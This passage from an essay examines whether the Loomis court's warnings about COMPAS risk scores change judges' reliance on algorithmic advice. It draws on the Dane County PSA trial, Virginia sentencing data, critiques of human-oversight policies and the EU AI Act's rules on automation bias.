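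A general drop in reliance could also produce this pattern, without people singling out correct advice for rejection. For example, people might follow correct advice 80 percent of the time and wrong advice 60 percent of the time, partly because correct advice more often matches what they already think. A warning that made them a quarter less likely to follow any advice would lower those rates to 60 and 45 percent, a drop of 20 percentage points for correct advice and 15 for wrong advice. They would still follow correct advice more often than wrong advice, but they would make more mistakes if the tool were more accurate than they are.

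The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods describes the warnings as ineffective or, when made much stronger than the court required, counterproductive. The claim that they were ineffective holds for bail decisions, as far as the sample could detect, but not for estimates and confidence. The evidence that a much stronger warning is counterproductive comes from one treatment and needs a replication with many more cases in which the machine is wrong.

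## What the findings mean for judges and for regulation

No published experiment seems to have given the Loomis warning to some judges and withheld it from others. The closest is *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), in which researchers showed judges how a risk assessment would have changed if the defendant's record had been different. That may help a judge understand a score, but gives no reason to doubt it. Researchers know more about how far real judges follow risk scores, which matters because a warning can only remove influence a score already has.

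### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with local priorities to recommend one of the two options. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge saw it in 948 cases and not in the other 943, but the researchers knew the recommendation in all 1,891.

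| PSA recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The recommendations moved decisions in both directions, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 points, from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, the same increase as among Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' lay participants in 2019. The exact match is a coincidence, since the trial's standard error was two points and the tools and tasks differed, but the similarity is some reassurance about using lay people to study how advice works.

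Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time. But the judge agreed with it about as often without having seen it, so most of the agreement was not due to the advice.

Measuring accuracy was harder, because nobody can observe what a defendant who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Let *g* be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The share who get cash bail unnecessarily is *g* minus the share who get a signature bond and do stay out of trouble. The researchers don't know *g*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels when they subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

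They found no significant difference, but even good advice would have been unlikely to produce one. If the PSA changed 5.6 decisions in every 100, and 60 percent of the changes were improvements, the error rate would fall by only about one percentage point, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that automatically following the PSA would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. In the fifty-case experiments, by contrast, the tool was more accurate than the participants. In Dane County, a warning that made the judge distrust all advice equally would probably have done no harm.

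### Whether judges over-rely on scores

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommends keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, found that judges often overrode it and that its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures from its recommendations, while Black offenders received longer sentences. In a simulation, always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. This result is tentative because the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. But if it is roughly right, a warning that made Virginia's judges trust the tool less could have sent more low-risk people to prison.

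Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and other research that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Their review also covers a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. If half of defendants would otherwise have been locked up, that would lower the share to 39 percent, a sizable drop. But more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias, and the randomized trial deserves more weight.

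The Wisconsin court wanted to keep judges from giving scores "undue weight". If judges already give them little weight, the warning addresses the wrong problem. Its effect would also differ from judge to judge. In a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by noticing aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of future misconduct. A general warning would encourage both groups to rely on their own judgment.

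The average effect can be small even if the effect in close cases is large. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. She suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to a judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge with that motive may follow advice without believing it, and a warning about accuracy wouldn't remove the motive. Five printed cautions might make the score a weaker excuse, but nobody has tested whether they do.

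### Whether a better warning would work

One response to the 2021 results is that the court chose a poor warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings made people take on less of an AI's bias, whereas the court's warning did not change bail decisions. Their result is still compatible with Engel and Grgić-Hlača's finding that a forceful warning was counterproductive, because relying less on advice helps when the advice is biased but usually not when it is mostly sound.

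A more useful warning would therefore have to help judges distinguish good advice from bad. It could give the share of people with a certain score who reoffended, or flag types of defendants for whom the tool often fails. But if someone knows where the tool fails, correcting it or withholding its score in those cases is more effective than a warning. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for working out when a decision-maker should receive a recommendation at all. Warnings make most sense for weaknesses that nobody can yet fix or locate, but judges don't know how to adjust for those either.

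### Access to the tool and proof that it works

Other critics think no wording can make up for what the defendant isn't allowed to examine. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that a defendant who sees only his answers and his score can't tell whether the score reflects his own record, a pattern in his group or a mismatch between the tool's reference population and Wisconsin's. The court listed such risks in the warning but gave defendants no way to find out whether those risks affected their own cases. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a defendant must show a flaw to get access but needs access to find the flaw.

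Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access, partly because public documents already described the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted it. The defence in that case could cite a similar program whose code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit of that code had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. Cen and colleagues surveyed 24 TrueAllele proceedings and found that courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. They suggest that other kinds of access can sometimes replace the code. With COMPAS, for example, a defence expert could enter the same file several times with a different age or sex and compare the scores.

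Finding out how often a tool's scores are right requires following up local defendants, which an independent researcher can do even if the formula stays secret. Seeing how the tool calculates a score isn't enough. Openness also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The inputs to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) are public, yet the tool didn't measurably improve decisions in Dane County. Access to the formula mainly helps a defendant who wants to show that something went wrong in his case, while a judge deciding how much weight to give a score needs error rates.

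### Notice, appeal and the right to contest a score

The warning may also serve purposes unrelated to how judges weigh scores. It gives defence lawyers a list of the scores' weaknesses to raise, in words that the state's highest court has approved. The 2021 experiment had no lawyers or appeals, so its results are not evidence against this use.

Defendants had some success in two later cases, though neither shows that the warning helped. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes *State v. Bolstad* (2021), in which the Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed a sentencing decision because the trial court had not explained its grounds. That decision rested on the duty to give reasons, not on the cautions in the warning. In *Henderson v. Stensberg* (2020), a federal district court in Wisconsin allowed a claim of racial bias in COMPAS to proceed under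 the equal protection clause, which Loomis had not invoked.

The warning can also work against the defendant, because an appeal court may assume that a judge who received the five cautions took them into account, and so be less willing to change the sentence. Researchers could test whether the warning helps defendants by comparing how often lawyers challenged scores, and how often they succeeded, before and after the ruling.

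### False assurance

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues more broadly against relying on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a false sense of security about flawed tools and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to whoever made the final decision. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well, because the justices could not establish how COMPAS worked but allowed its use partly because a warned judge would make the final decision.

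Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The Dane County results don't fully support either side of this argument. The judge rejected many of the PSA's harsher recommendations and made fewer errors than the PSA would have made alone, so human oversight did some good. But the judge did about as well without the PSA, so the PSA would fail Green's requirement that a tool improve decisions.

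A defender of risk tools could reply that Green's test would leave defendants with unaided judges, who have never had to pass a similar test. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that following an algorithm's release recommendations could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or incarceration by up to 41.9 percent. But the simulation replaced judges' choices with the algorithm's, so it doesn't show what happens when judges receive a recommendation and remain free to ignore it, which is the arrangement Green wants agencies to justify.

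### Who chooses between the two kinds of error

Engel has also argued for changing the tool. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue that a judge who acts on a COMPAS score also accepts a particular balance between jailing harmless people and releasing people who reoffend, and that nobody tells the judge what that balance is. They are responding to the company behind COMPAS, which maintains that its software only estimates risk and that judges decide what to do about it.

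They counted both errors among 1,440 Broward County defendants, supposing that a judge jailed everyone at or above a given score. With a cut-off of seven, the judge would wrongly jail 239 people and wrongly release 275. With a cut-off of four, the numbers would be 577 and 73. The lower cut-off therefore prevents 202 wrongful releases at the cost of 338 wrongful detentions, which is worthwhile only for someone who considers a wrongful release at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful detention. The most accurate cut-off was nine. (Engel and colleagues call four "medium risk" and seven "high risk", although the COMPAS manual they cite starts those bands at five and eight.)

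Engel and his coauthors also built a corrected version of the risk score that was more accurate and less biased against Black and young defendants, but slightly increased the number of released people who reoffended. They argue that legislators, or courts where the constitution allows it, should openly choose the balance between these goals, and that the software should then apply it. They don't claim that their own version strikes the right balance.

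The company's defence is stronger than Engel and colleagues allow. The same scores produce both sets of errors, depending on where the judge sets the cut-off. COMPAS influences that choice through its risk labels, but a published table of errors at each cut-off would show the trade-off without any change to the algorithm. A single legislated balance between errors would also be too crude, since wrongly releasing someone likely to commit a violent crime is worse than wrongly releasing a likely shoplifter. Legislators could set different balances for different offences. But COMPAS scores are rankings, so each jurisdiction would need its own data to turn a balance into a cut-off. Judges would also have to follow that cut-off, and evidence from Dane County and Virginia suggests many wouldn't.

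### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act relies on informed human overseers for a much wider range of systems. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output and override them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the Act's term for people's tendency to follow a system's output automatically or too readily. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out these requirements.

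The rule does not yet apply to risk assessment in criminal cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include criminal proceedings. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

Article 14 goes further than the Loomis warning because it also governs how providers design their systems. But the power to override adds little for judges, since American judges already have it and use it often. The clause on automation bias is closest to the Wisconsin remedy and rests on the same assumption, that people who know about a danger will act differently. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act. Rejecting good advice out of misplaced confidence may be just as common, at least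 among judges.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. Providers must enable awareness, but over-reliance happens in the organization that uses the system, and depends partly on motivation and working conditions that the provider doesn't control. The Act does require that organization to appoint competent overseers. Enforcement would still be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

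EU legislators required more than awareness in one area, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match far more easily than whether one person remained aware of a bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements to refer to current research on how people use AI advice. There is still time for this, because most of the standards for high-risk systems are still in development. Only the one on quality management has been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The drafters could require providers to test both whether people understand a system's limitations and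 how using it changes their decisions.
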